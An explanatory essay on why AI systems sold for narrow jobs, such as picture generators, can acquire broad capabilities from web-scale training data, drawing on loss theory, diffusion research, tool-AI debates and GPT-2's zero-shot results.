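# How a narrow drawing or tool AI can acquire broad capabilities from web-scale data, and what this means for forecasting

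## What it means for an AI system to be narrow

A text-to-image model turns a written description, such as "a red cup on a wooden table", into a picture. Companies build and sell these models for that one job, so people usually call them narrow AI, along with chess programs, face recognisers and route planners. The contrasting term, general-purpose AI, covers systems such as ChatGPT that can write an essay, fix a computer program and explain a tax form.

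Developers train picture generators on web-scale data, which means data from a large part of the public internet. This data consists of captioned images, including street scenes, circuit diagrams, X-rays, maps, film stills and pages of handwriting. A system that learns to reproduce them may learn a good deal about perspective, anatomy, spelling and how liquids pour. Predicting what the system can do requires knowing how much it has learned, and the label "narrow" is little help because people use it for several properties at once.

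*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) gives a typical definition, in which a narrow AI is deliberately trained for one task or a small set of tasks, needs retraining for new ones, and has a small scope of capability. This definition covers both how a system is built and what it can do. Aguirre also defines narrow AI by its predictability. Like ordinary software, it has a predictable scope and behaviour, even where its results are unpredictable. A top chess program makes moves that no human could foresee, but it will not generally do anything except play chess. Under this second definition, a product description is not enough to show that a system is narrow, because somebody has to know in advance what the system will and will not do.

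### Task, data, interface and capability

This section distinguishes four properties of an AI system. The task is the single job that the system's makers build and sell it to do. The training data can be narrow or broad in content, regardless of volume. The interface is the form of the system's input and output, such as text in and pictures out. Capability is everything the system can do, including latent capability, which means skills it has but does not show in ordinary use.

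| System | Task | Training data | Interface | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, chess version | Win at chess | Games against itself | Board position in, move out | Chess |
| Weather model | Forecast the weather | Decades of atmospheric records | Grid of measurements in, later grid out | Weather |
| Speech transcriber | Write down what people say | Recorded speech with transcripts, often from the web | Sound in, text out | At least transcription |
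| Next-word predictor | Predict the next word | Text from much of the web | Text in, text out | Very broad |
| Text-to-image model | Draw what a caption describes | Captioned images from the web | Text in, picture out | At least drawing |

AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the company DeepMind, is the clearest case of a narrow product made by a fairly general method. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it no knowledge of how to play a game beyond the rules. Its core is a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers called weights that turn an input into an output. The network takes a board position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. A search procedure uses these outputs to explore promising sequences of moves, and the program plays both sides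 of a game, using the search to choose its moves. Training then adjusts the weights to bring the estimate closer to the real result and the move probabilities closer to those produced by the search.

With the same network design and almost the same settings, AlphaZero overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and the champion shogi (Japanese chess) program Elmo after less than two. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaZero was the first to demonstrate that a game program can be both general and strong.

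But Silver and colleagues trained a separate instance of AlphaZero for each game, so "general" here describes the learning method, and the finished chess network plays only chess. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) calls the algorithm that produces networks for games an "intelligent system" and the network it produces for one game a "skill program". The blogger Scott Alexander makes the same point informally in *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, where he says that AlphaZero's learning algorithm can learn board games but could not learn to invent rockets, because rocketry is not a game it can play against itself. He calls the distinction between narrow and general "a spook", useful as terminology but confusing to anyone who takes it for a sharp division.

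The label "narrow" or "general-purpose" can describe either a finished product or a learning method, and specifying which one removes much of the confusion. Aguirre's table of AI types lists chess-playing programs as narrow AI and MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, as general-purpose AI. This makes most sense if "narrow" describes the chess programs as finished products and "general-purpose" describes MuZero's learning method.

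AlphaZero also shows how narrow data produce a narrow system. During self-play, it discovered the twelve most popular human chess openings without any human games to copy. It learned which openings were good or bad from the results of its own games. Those games contained nothing about any other subject, so the network became superhuman at chess without becoming broad. A weather model learns from far more data, but its decades of temperature, pressure, wind and humidity values all concern the atmosphere.

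A speech transcriber's task is as narrow as the weather model's, but its data is broad because people talk about everything. Sound alone often doesn't determine the words. "Knight" and "night" sound the same, for example, and a transcriber that has learned something about chess will more often choose the right one when the next word is "bishop".

The next-word predictor is the extreme case, because its training task is about as narrow as a task can be. Aguirre notes that some people have called language models narrow AI for this reason, but he thinks the label is misleading because predicting text well takes so many different abilities. The entry *Narrow AI* on the forum LessWrong similarly describes language models as fairly general, treating generality as a matter of degree and the domain of text as large. A text predictor's skills are also easy to find, because people can pose almost any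 intellectual task in writing and read the answer in writing, whereas a picture generator may have learned things that nobody thinks to ask for in a picture.

### How text predictors and picture generators learn

Training starts with random weights and adjusts them to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts its data. For each weight, an algorithm calculates whether a small increase or decrease would lower the loss, then moves the weight slightly in that direction. It repeats this process a huge number of times.

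For a text predictor the data are documents cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads the beginning of a passage and gives a probability to every possible next token. The loss on that token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the one that really came next. Suppose a passage runs "The capital of France is" and the next word is "Paris". A model that gave "Paris" a probability of 0.5 has a loss of about 0.69 on that word. At a probability of 0.01 the loss is about 4.6, and at certainty it is zero. Over a text of N tokens the training loss is the average:

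L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens)

Pretraining is the first and largest phase of training, in which a model learns to predict or reconstruct broad data. In March 2025, Aguirre estimated that training models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini took 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The training text amounts to a large fraction of all the good-quality text people have ever written.

A model that has only been pretrained continues documents. Given a question, it may answer or it may add more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Developers correct this with instruction tuning, a short period of further training on requests paired with suitable responses, which teaches the model to follow requests in a set format. They usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, each answer receives a score, and the scores are used to adjust the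 model's weights.

Zero-shot use means giving a model a task in a prompt, with no examples of the task and no training specifically for it. For instance, a user might ask a model to translate a Danish sentence into Portuguese when nobody trained it as a translator. The pretraining data may still contain Danish sentences next to their Portuguese translations. "Zero-shot" describes how people built and prompted the model, and doesn't guarantee that the pretraining data contained no examples of the task.

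Aguirre points out that feedback training in effect gives a language model reward signals from thousands of people across many kinds of work, and that the model inherits significant generality from them. Models that have not yet had this training are therefore better evidence of what next-word prediction alone can produce than finished chatbots are.

Many picture generators use a method called diffusion. The developers take an image from the training set, add random noise to it, and train a network to work out what noise they added. In symbols, with x₀ for the clean image, ε for the noise and a number a between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the image survives:

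noisy image = √a × x₀ + √(1 − a) × ε

The network takes the noisy image, the noise level and the caption as input and outputs an estimate of the noise ε. The loss is the squared difference between the estimate and the true noise, averaged over images and noise levels. To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the estimated noise, typically over tens of steps, with the caption guiding each step.

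The network relies on different information depending on the noise level. With light noise, it mostly restores edges and texture from nearby pixels. With heavy noise, almost nothing of the picture remains, so a good guess has to come from the caption and from regularities in other images, such as cups standing on tables with their open end up and shadows in one scene falling the same way. Other generators split images into tokens instead of using diffusion, and predict the tokens much as a language model predicts words. Aguirre notes that most multimodal models, which handle several kinds of data, treat text, images and sound alike as tokens to predict.

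Each of these pretraining losses falls whenever the network predicts any part of the data better, and none contains a term for the product's purpose. Even if a developer intends to sell illustrations for children's books, better predictions of X-rays and circuit diagrams in the data also lower the loss.

### Tool AI and narrow AI

"Narrow" describes the breadth of an AI system's capabilities. People often treat "tool AI" as another name for narrow AI, but that term is about agency. A tool AI answers or produces something on request and does not pursue goals of its own.

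Holden Karnofsky, then a co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described the idea of a tool in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the passage. A tool in his sense calculates which action would maximise some parameter, given the existing data, and then summarises that calculation for the user. An agent makes the same calculation and then executes the action. His example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, shows the best one, and leaves the driver free to ignore it.

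This definition doesn't limit how much the calculation covers. Karnofsky thought it was possible to have a "tool-AGI", a system with general intelligence that only displays its conclusions. He expected it to be far safer than an agent. An agent can still be narrow. AlphaZero selects and plays its own moves in a match, but it can only play chess.

Two objections to the proposal bear on modern systems. The first, from commenters on the post, is that a tool AI is easy to convert into an agent. Karnofsky's own definition supports them, since the two designs differ only in the last instruction. The second is that he assumed programmers can separate the calculation from the action in the code, though he said he was not highly confident in this intuition. Nobody writes a separate scoring step into a text predictor or a diffusion model. Training sets the weights, and what the network computes on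 the way to its output is hard to read. A developer can still decide what to do with the output, but the design does not provide the transparent view into the system's reasoning that Karnofsky hoped for. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute redescribed the proposal as "non-self-modifying planning Oracles", an oracle being a system that only answers questions. This description also does not limit the system to a small range of subjects.

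*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) comes closer to the case of the picture generator. Drexler describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services that perform tasks for people, with agents as one class of product among others. He argues that bounding a system's task does not require bounding its knowledge of the world. For example, developers train translation systems on open-ended text, and extensive knowledge of the world can improve a translation. He concludes that a system can know a great deal and stay safely focused on its job. But if a translator can have wide knowledge while providing a bounded service, that service gives forecasters only weak evidence of how much the translator has learned.

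Aguirre separates three properties where Karnofsky separates two: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He sees the greatest danger in systems where all three are high, and he aims his policy proposals at them. A text-to-image model has almost no autonomy, since it draws when someone asks and then stops, but it is highly competent at drawing. Its generality is unknown and can't be inferred from its low autonomy.

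### Breadth and generality

Aguirre's "generality" covers both having many skills and being able to acquire new ones. Breadth is the better word for the first, which leaves generality for learning new skills efficiently. Chollet wrote his paper largely to separate the two. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its priors (the knowledge built into it), its experience (the data or practice it has had) and how far the new situations differ from the old. Skill alone proves little, because developers with unlimited priors or training data can give a system as much of it as they like.

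Chollet also grades generalization, the ability to handle situations unlike those a system has met before. A system with local generalization can handle new examples of a known task, such as unseen photographs of cats and dogs. One with broad generalization can handle a whole category of tasks, including situations its makers did not foresee, as a household robot would if it could make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. One with extreme generalization can handle entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019 Chollet knew of no example of this outside biology, and he proposed a set of puzzles, ARC, to measure progress. According to Aguirre, OpenAI's o3 model had reportedly solved them at human level by March 2025, so the 2019 judgement is no longer a safe guide to what systems can do. By Chollet's standard, though, the meaning of a score depends on the training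 that went into it.

Chollet also distinguishes situations that are new only to the system from those that are new to its developer as well, and this distinction matters more for web-scale data. He had in mind cases where the developer knows at least as much about the task as the system does. But nobody has read a training set that covers much of the internet, so systems now commonly have skills that surprise their developers even though the data contained thousands of examples. Such a skill adds breadth, though it may require only local generalization, and it still makes a forecast based on the product's label wrong.

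In *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, a self-published monograph, Kriuk (2026) uses a similar distinction to argue that scale does not lead to general intelligence. He grants that large pretrained models cover a very wide variety of tasks, but argues that they adapt to new ones only with human help and cannot change their own structure, so scale yields "broader narrow intelligence". Many researchers would dispute this argument. But even if Kriuk is right, broader narrow intelligence is enough to make a picture generator hard to predict, so the argument below requires breadth but not generality.

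### The argument step by step

Aguirre argues that GPT-4 effectively had to learn many different tasks to predict well, because its training data contained the outputs of those tasks. This is the core of the argument below, which extends the reasoning from text to other kinds of data. Statements 1 to 4 are the premises, and 5 is the conclusion.

1. **Web data record the results of many processes.** A chess score records play, a court judgment records legal reasoning, and a photograph of a wet street records how water reflects light. AlphaZero's games and a weather archive do not meet this condition, since each records one process or a few related ones.

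2. **Predicting the data better requires modelling those processes.** Word frequencies and common textures lower the loss for a while. The claim is that further gains eventually have to come from something that works like the process behind the data, as with the transcriber that needs a little chess.

3. **Training at scale finds such models, not only surface shortcuts.** A shortcut is a pattern that gives the right answer on the training data for the wrong reason. Chollet warned that training methods are good at finding them, and gave as an example image classifiers that rely on texture. This premise can fail even if the previous one holds, because a better model may exist without training ever reaching it.

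4. **Users can reach the resulting skills through the system's interface.** Text makes this easy. A picture generator has to show what it has learned in a picture, and a skill that never affects its output makes no practical difference until someone connects the network to something else.

5. **A narrow task therefore does not bound capability.** The conclusion is weaker than the claim that every narrow product is secretly broad. It says that for a system trained on web-scale data, the job on the label sets no upper limit on what the system can do, and that a forecaster has to find the limit some other way.

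## The argument that predicting web data requires general knowledge

Premise 1, that web data record the results of many processes, is easy to accept for text. Besides essays and conversation, the web holds temperature logs, laboratory results, bug reports and annotated chess games, whose contents depend on more than how people tend to put words together. But people seldom write down some kinds of knowledge, such as how to balance a bicycle or judge by touch whether dough is ready, and a written record can fit more than one explanation of what produced it. The premise therefore supports the claim that web data contain broad but incomplete knowledge. Premise 2, that predicting such records better requires modelling the processes behind them, is harder to establish, and the argument for it starts from a property of the loss.

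### What lowers the loss

Call P the true distribution of the data, meaning the probability with which each possible document or picture turns up, and call Q the distribution that the model predicts. The expected loss is the average of −log Q(x) over data drawn from P. Since −log Q(x) equals −log P(x) plus log(P(x)/Q(x)), the average splits into two parts:

expected loss = H(P) + D(P‖Q)

H(P) = −Σ P(x) log P(x)

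D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

H(P) is the entropy of the data, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. D(P‖Q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss from a model's wrong probabilities. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) explains that the entropy depends only on the data, and that the divergence is never negative and is zero only when P and Q are identical. Training can therefore lower the expected loss only by bringing Q closer to P.

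Loss calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. Suppose that web pages continue the words "the sky is" with "blue" 80% of the time and "clear" 20% of the time. The entropy of the next word is then 0.50 nats. A model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.69 nats, and a model that overestimates "blue" at 0.95 does only slightly better, at 0.64. A model that gives the correct probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2, has an expected loss of 0.50, the lowest possible.

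Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, used this split to estimate how much models had left to learn. They trained networks of increasing size on web images and found that the loss levelled off towards a constant. They took the constant as the entropy and the remainder as the divergence, which assumes that an unlimited network with unlimited data would match the distribution exactly. For images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, the constant was about 602 nats per image, and models with a billion weights came within a few nats of it. At 32 by 32 pixels it was about 6,800 nats, and a near-perfect model would have needed enormously more computing power. They could not estimate the entropy for language.

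The formula requires the model's probabilities to match those of the data, but it doesn't specify how the network computes them. A table listing every possible document with its probability would reach the minimum without containing any arithmetic or physics. But nobody could build such a table, because most passages longer than a sentence or two occur only once. The network has to derive probabilities for new text from something much more compact than a list, which could be a model of whatever produced the text.

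### Answers that somebody had to work out

In *Aren’t AIs just predicting the next token?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies their book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe an online transcript of a student interviewing an old physics professor. The professor thinks silently about a question, then answers it. The transcript contains only the answer, but predicting it accurately involves predicting the silent thinking, which depends on how the professor understood the question, what he or she knows, and how he or she applies that knowledge. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an AI able to predict a novel answer the first time it appears must be able to reason about physics at least as well as the professor.

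Most of the words in such an answer are ordinary English and need no physics. Suppose it contains the phrase "so the pressure drops", and that "drops" and "rises" would seem equally likely to someone who knows no physics. A model that can't do the physics then has a loss of 0.69 nats on "drops", while a model that can work out the answer has almost none. A model trained on fifty textbooks that contain the same question would also have almost none, so the example needs a novel answer. The argument holds even if such passages are rare, but the strength of the training pressure depends on how often they occur.

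The professor may also be wrong. Yudkowsky points out elsewhere that training rewards a language model for predicting human errors, which is harder than making them. Predicting a person's mistake in a calculation requires knowing a good deal about both the calculation and the person.

Yudkowsky's clearest example is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes and then the primes themselves, such as "8,633, 89, 97". The writer only had to choose two primes and multiply them, but a model that predicts from left to right gets the product first, so it has to factor 8,633 to predict 89. The product determines the primes, so they have no remaining entropy, and all of the model's loss on them is divergence. Nobody knows a practical way to factor such products on an ordinary computer when the primes are hundreds of digits long, and some widely used encryption depends on that difficulty.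 Yudkowsky does not expect language models to factor numbers that large. He argues from the example that predicting text can take more skill than writing it, so the loss can reward skill beyond human ability.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has made a similar point about murder mysteries. To predict the killer's name when the detective reveals it, a model must solve the case from the evidence. The novelist, however, may have picked a killer first and then planted the clues. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) quotes Sutskever's remark and tests the idea on artificial data.

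In one experiment, a short program starts with a random row of 32 zeros and ones and updates it four times by a fixed rule. The network sees the starting row with its first few digits deleted and has to predict the final row, so it has to guess the deleted digits, a step the program doesn't require. The network's loss fell to the theoretical minimum, though the computing power needed grew exponentially with the number of deleted digits, as one would expect if the network had learned to try every possible set of missing digits and discard those that conflicted with the output so far. In another experiment, a program generated sequences from a table of probabilities, and the network saw only part of the table. The network learned to use the visible part and estimate the rest from the sequence, a procedure that appears nowhere in the program.

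These experiments show that training on prediction can produce a skill that the source of the data did not use. They also test the argument under favorable conditions, because nearly every example rewarded the same skill. In web data, the examples that reward any one skill are scattered across a huge number of unrelated documents.

Finzi and colleagues also found a case where the network probably learned something other than the original process. They trained networks to predict the result of applying another simple rule many times. Networks that had to produce the final row directly could not run every step, and appear to have learned to recognise moving patterns and what happens when they collide. Given enough computing power, networks that could write out the intermediate rows abruptly switched to using what was probably the rule itself. A picture generator probably has the same limit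 as the first networks. It cannot trace every ray of light, but rules of thumb about shadows and reflections would lower its loss.

### Prediction and compression

A good predictor can also serve as a good compressor. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (2024) summarises Claude Shannon's source coding theory as implying that an optimal code uses −log₂ p bits for a message to which the model gave probability p, so a word with a probability of 0.5 takes one bit. The sender and the receiver both run the model, and the sender transmits only what the model failed to predict. The average training loss, converted from nats to bits, is the compressed file's length per token. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) concludes that learning to compress well is equivalent to language modelling.

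Shared knowledge shortens messages in such a scheme. If the sender and receiver can both factor numbers, the sender can leave the primes out of Yudkowsky's list and send only the products. Similarly, the professor's answer takes fewer bits to send when both people know physics, because the sender doesn't have to spell out the words they can both work out from the question.

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, tried this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights that DeepMind trained primarily on text. It compressed patches of photographs to 43.4 per cent of their raw size, compared with 58.5 per cent for the image format PNG, and recorded speech to 16.4 per cent, compared with 30.3 per cent for the audio format FLAC. These figures exclude the size of the model itself, which would outweigh the reduction unless the amount of data were very large.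 The result shows that a text predictor can exploit regularities in data very different from its training text. It is weaker evidence that Chinchilla had learned what photographs depict, since it could have picked up many of these regularities from the earlier part of each patch.

The equivalence holds for simple compressors too. Delétang and colleagues point out that gzip, a standard file-compression program, can serve as a generator. Gzip mostly exploits repeated strings, and it shrinks English text a good deal without any knowledge of the subject. A model can therefore reach a moderate loss with little knowledge, and premise 2 concerns the gains that remain after it has learned the simple regularities.

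### Three pictures

The argument also applies to pictures in which one part depends on another because of human reasoning or physics.

The first example is a photograph of a whiteboard with an unfinished sum, "47 + 36 =", written on it. To complete the sum, a generator has to read the handwriting, recognise addition, calculate 83, and write it in the same handwriting. It could draw a convincing whiteboard, with marker strokes and a reflection of the window, without doing any of that.

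The second picture is a chess diagram labelled "mate in two", meaning that White can force checkmate on the second move whatever Black replies. The arrow showing the first move is still to be drawn. A generator that has learned only how chess diagrams look will draw an arrow from a white piece to a plausible square. Drawing the correct arrow requires using the rules of chess to find a first move and check it against every legal reply. The person who composed the puzzle may have started from the final checkmate and worked backwards, as the novelist started from the murderer.

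The third example is a glass of water tipping off a table. Generating this scene requires knowing that a glass whose weight has passed the edge will fall, that water leaves over the lower side of the rim, and that the glass stays whole until it hits something. A video generator also has to get the timing right. A fall from a table 75 centimetres high takes about 0.4 seconds, or about nine frames at 24 frames per second, and the glass moves further in each frame than in the one before. The exact shape of the splash is nearly unpredictable, so many different pictures are acceptable, unlike the sum, which has only one correct answer.

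Diffusion training can reward this knowledge directly. Suppose a training photograph shows the finished sum, and noise has blurred the last digit until it could be a 3 or an 8. The estimate that minimises squared error is the average of the possible clean pictures, weighted by their probabilities. A network that cannot add therefore predicts a blend of both digits, which increases its loss. If the network can work out that 7 and 6 make 13, it can predict a clear 3 instead. It will still be wrong sometimes, because some whiteboards in web photographs contain mistakes, and training rewards matching those too.

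The psychologist Gary Marcus disputes that drawing such things well would amount to understanding them, but the argument depends only on the narrower claim that knowing arithmetic, chess and mechanics would lower the loss. How much it would lower the loss is a separate question.

### What training reaches

The argument so far is about what a better predictor would need, but training may never produce one. The network has limited weights and data, and a language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, even though a person may have spent hours writing the sentence. Critics of Yudkowsky's argument point out that a perfect predictor of web text would have to factor enormous numbers. Nobody thinks training will produce a model that can do this, so the abilities of a perfect predictor are poor evidence about real models.

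This objection refutes any forecast that derives a model's abilities from the formula, but it doesn't refute premise 2, which requires only that a model at its present level would benefit from learning more about the processes that produce the data. Yudkowsky was answering people who held that a system trained on human text could not exceed human ability. To answer them, he needs only to show that the loss keeps falling after the system reaches human ability.

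The opposite mistake is to infer from the simplicity of the training task that the network must be simple inside. Scott Alexander argues against this in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He draws an analogy with evolution, which selected humans for survival and reproduction, though a person doing a sum is not thinking about either. He also cites Anthropic's research on how its language model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The researchers found that Claude represents quantities such as its position in the line as curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the curves. Claude had learned to keep track of line length, and a table of which words tend to precede a line break would not have been enough. But line breaks are common, so training rewarded this skill constantly.

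### Skills that rarely matter

Most of the skills in the examples above come up far less often. Suppose that a skill matters for one token in 100,000 and lowers the loss on that token by 3 nats, which is like raising the probability of the right token from 5 per cent to nearly 100. The average loss falls by 3/100,000, or 0.00003 nats. If the loss is around 2 nats per token, that is an improvement of 0.0015 per cent. Two training runs that differ only in their random starting weights could easily differ by more.

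A network can still learn the skill despite the small average saving, because training adjusts the weights on individual examples. A trillion tokens would include ten million on which the skill matters, and the possible saving at each of those is large. However, a small network may lower its loss more by using the same weights for more common patterns, which is one reason rare skills tend to be learned late. Some skills are useful in many kinds of text. Addition helps with invoices, recipes, sports results and homework, so its total effect is larger than any one of these would suggest.

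The calculation is a bigger problem for forecasting than for the argument itself. If a skill changes the loss by 0.00003 nats, nobody can tell from the loss whether a model has it. Finzi and colleagues make the related point that two models trained on different data can reach the same loss and still differ greatly in how well they transfer to new tasks.

Henighan and colleagues took generators of 32-by-32-pixel images, replaced the last layer of each with a classifier, and trained the whole network further to name the object in each image. Larger generators made better classifiers, and the improvement continued smoothly even at sizes where the generating loss had almost stopped falling. They concluded that much of the information about meaning lies in the "last few bits" of the loss. However, the further training changed every weight, so the generators did not contain the finished classifiers.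 Henighan and colleagues also mention another possible explanation, that pretraining mainly keeps a large network from memorising its classification examples. Under either explanation, the nearly flat loss curve was a poor guide to how useful the network had become.

### Texture, structure and noise

In a picture, the meaning makes up a much smaller share of the information. Sander Dieleman, a researcher at Google DeepMind, explains why in *Generative modelling in latent space* (2025) with a photograph of a dog in a field. The grass contains a great deal of information because the position of each blade is hard to predict from its neighbours. People see only "grass" and would not notice if every blade moved, but they would immediately notice a small change to the dog's eyes. A loss that counts every pixel equally gives the grass far more weight than the eyes.

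Several measurements suggest that much of the information in an image has little to do with what it depicts. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020), an early and influential paper on diffusion, found that more than half of its image models' code length described distortions that people cannot see. Henighan and colleagues estimated that an average caption gave their models about 8 nats of information about its image, while a 32-by-32-pixel image contains some 6,000 nats or more. They calculated that such an image was worth only two or three words to their best models.

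Finzi and colleagues compared kinds of data using a quantity they call epiplexity, the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can absorb from data into its weights. Web text had the most, followed by chess games, and small photographs had the least. Over 99 per cent of the information in the photographs was random to the learner. Estimates for much larger training runs also ranked text highest. Video had even less than still images of the same resolution, probably because successive frames are so alike. A video of the falling glass records its motion, for example, but its frames mostly repeat the same table and wall.

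So an image model is under less pressure to learn meaning than a text model. In the text "47 + 36 = 83", the answer is a large part of what the model has to predict. In a photograph of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, a digit 20 pixels wide and 30 high covers about 0.06 per cent of the area. Early image models showed the effects. *Hierarchical Autoregressive Image Models with Auxiliary Decoders* (De Fauw, Dieleman and Simonyan, 2019) reported that models which predict an image piece by piece tend to capture local structure but often produce images that are incoherent as a whole.

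Diffusion partly corrects for this, because its loss separates coarse structure from fine detail. In natural images, broad shapes carry much more power than fine detail, while the added noise is equally strong at every scale. *Diffusion is spectral autoregression* (Dieleman, 2024) explains that a little noise therefore hides only the fine detail, and more noise gradually hides larger shapes. When the model generates a picture, it reverses this sequence, settling the broad layout before the details. Developers can choose how much each noise level counts towards the loss, and so how much weight training gives to layout or texture.

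Choi, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Prioritized Training of Diffusion Models*, investigated what a network learns at each noise level. They added noise to a picture, had a trained model reconstruct it, and compared the result with the original. The signal-to-noise ratio is a/(1 − a), where a is the share of the image that survives in the noising formula given earlier.

| Ratio of signal to noise | Value of a | What the reconstruction shared with the original |
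|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | Below about 0.01 | Broad features, such as the overall colours |
| 0.01 to 1 | About 0.01 to 0.5 | Recognisable content |
| Above 1 | Above 0.5 | Almost everything |

Choi and colleagues concluded that the network learns recognisable content mainly at moderate noise levels, and that what it learns at light noise is mostly detail people can't see. The usual training weighting already favoured moderate noise, and they shifted the emphasis further away from light noise. With the new weighting, a standard measure of how far generated pictures differ from real ones fell from 9.60 to 6.95 for birds and from 7.86 to 6.92 for faces.

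Most current generators make another correction before diffusion starts. A separate network compresses each picture into a smaller representation, called a latent, which preserves objects and their arrangement but drops much of the exact texture, and the generator trains on these latents. *High Fidelity Image Synthesis With Deep VAEs In Latent Space* (2023) explains that this helps a related type of generator because the global features of an image make up only a few bits, so they count for more once the invisible details are gone. Finzi and colleagues likewise found much more learnable structure in images after converting them into tokens.

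These methods push the network harder to learn structure that people can see, which is not always the structure that matters in the three examples. The position of a falling glass is a large-scale feature, so training at heavy and moderate noise pushes the network to get it right. A digit on a whiteboard is a small detail. The model probably settles it late, when noise is light and the loss is weighted less, and the compression into latents may already have blurred it. A wrong chess move barely raises the loss as long as the arrow looks like an arrow. Learning arithmetic and chess would still lower a picture generator's loss, but by so little that premise 2 gives only weak grounds for expecting it to learn them from pixels alone.

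### Good prediction and long outputs

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that even if a language model predicts extremely well, its errors can compound when it generates text. During training, the model predicts each token from a real passage, but during generation it continues from its own earlier output. After an error, it is continuing a passage unlike those in its training data, which makes further errors more likely. For example, a model commenting on a chess game might write that White has captured the queen when White has not. Chess books rarely contain that kind of mistake, so the model has had little training in recovering from it, and the rest of the commentary builds on a false position.

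A simple version of the objection assumes that each token has the same independent chance e of an error that ruins the output. The chance that n tokens contain no such error is (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is one in a thousand, an output of 1,000 tokens succeeds about 37 per cent of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens succeeds about once in 22,000 times.

The weak point is the assumption that errors are permanent. People often make mistakes in long pieces of work, but they still finish because they notice and correct them. In 2023, users who challenged ChatGPT about an illegal chess move often got an apology and another illegal move. Later systems are much better at correcting mistakes. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 write out long chains of working and often go back to fix a step, and programming agents run their code, read the error messages and try again. Long outputs fail far less often than a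 fixed chance of fatal error at each step would imply.

But as Yudkowsky and Soares note, developers train modern language models not only to predict text but also with reinforcement learning, which gives the models practice at continuing from their own output. LeCun was right that a low prediction loss does not guarantee good long outputs. A pretrained model may judge a chess position correctly and still fail to play a whole game. A forecaster who saw only the failed game would underestimate what further training could bring out.

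The problem is milder for image generators. A diffusion model works on the whole image at every step and typically takes only tens of steps, so errors have fewer chances to accumulate. But it settles the layout early, and *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how it then generates fine detail conditional on the coarse structure. If the early steps leave room for only one digit after "47 + 36 =", the later steps will probably draw a single well-formed digit, which is wrong because the answer is 83.

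## Text, code and speech tools that learned more than their task

Text predictors offer the longest record for checking premise 3, that training at scale finds the skills that would lower the loss. The record starts with OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. Both are far weaker than current systems, but OpenAI tested them when they had been trained only on next-word prediction, without instruction tuning.

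### GPT-2 and the French that was left over

Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, began from a version of the argument above. Suppose a web page gives an English sentence and then its French translation. Training a program only to translate minimizes its loss on the French words. Training a text predictor minimizes that same loss plus the loss on every other word of the page, so a predictor that does as well as possible on the whole page also translates as well as possible. Whether training would get near that point was uncertain. In early experiments on a simplified version of the problem, large enough models learned several tasks this way, but much more slowly than models trained on the tasks directly.

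The training dataset, WebText, consisted of pages linked from the discussion site Reddit, limited to links with a score of at least three. After cleaning, it held slightly over 8 million documents and 40 gigabytes of text. The four models trained on it ranged from 117 million to 1.5 billion weights, and the largest was called GPT-2. The table gives GPT-2's results without training on any of the tasks. The scores for reading, summaries and translation measure overlap with human answers, on scales from 0 to 100.

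| Task | GPT-2 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Give the last word of a long passage | 63.2% correct | 59.2% for the best earlier system |
| Work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to | 70.7% correct | About 7 points lower for the best earlier system |
| Answer questions about a document | 55 | 89 for people |
| Answer factual questions from memory | 4.1% correct | 30 to 50% for systems that look up documents |
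| Summarise a news article | 21.4 | 21.0 for three random sentences from the article |
| Translate French into English | 11.5 | 33.5 for the best system trained without paired translations |
| Translate English into French | 5 | Slightly better for word-by-word substitution |

GPT-2's reading score matched or beat those of three out of four systems that had trained on more than 127,000 question-and-answer pairs. Some of that score came from shortcuts, which are a concern for premise 3. Given a "who" question, for example, GPT-2 often just picked a name from the document. Its summaries were poor, but they show how ordinary text can contain examples of a task. To get a summary, the researchers added "TL;DR:" after the article. Web users put this abbreviation of "too long; didn't read" before a short version of a text. Without it, the summary score fell from 21.4 to 15.0.

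The French result surprised the researchers, who had removed non-English pages. They ran a language detector over WebText and found about 10 megabytes of French, one part in 4,000 of the data and about 500 times less than other researchers typically used to train translation models without paired examples. The filter worked on whole pages, so it missed French sentences inside English pages. One page quoted a Canadian politician in French and then explained what he had said, and another compared the English and French words for perfume.

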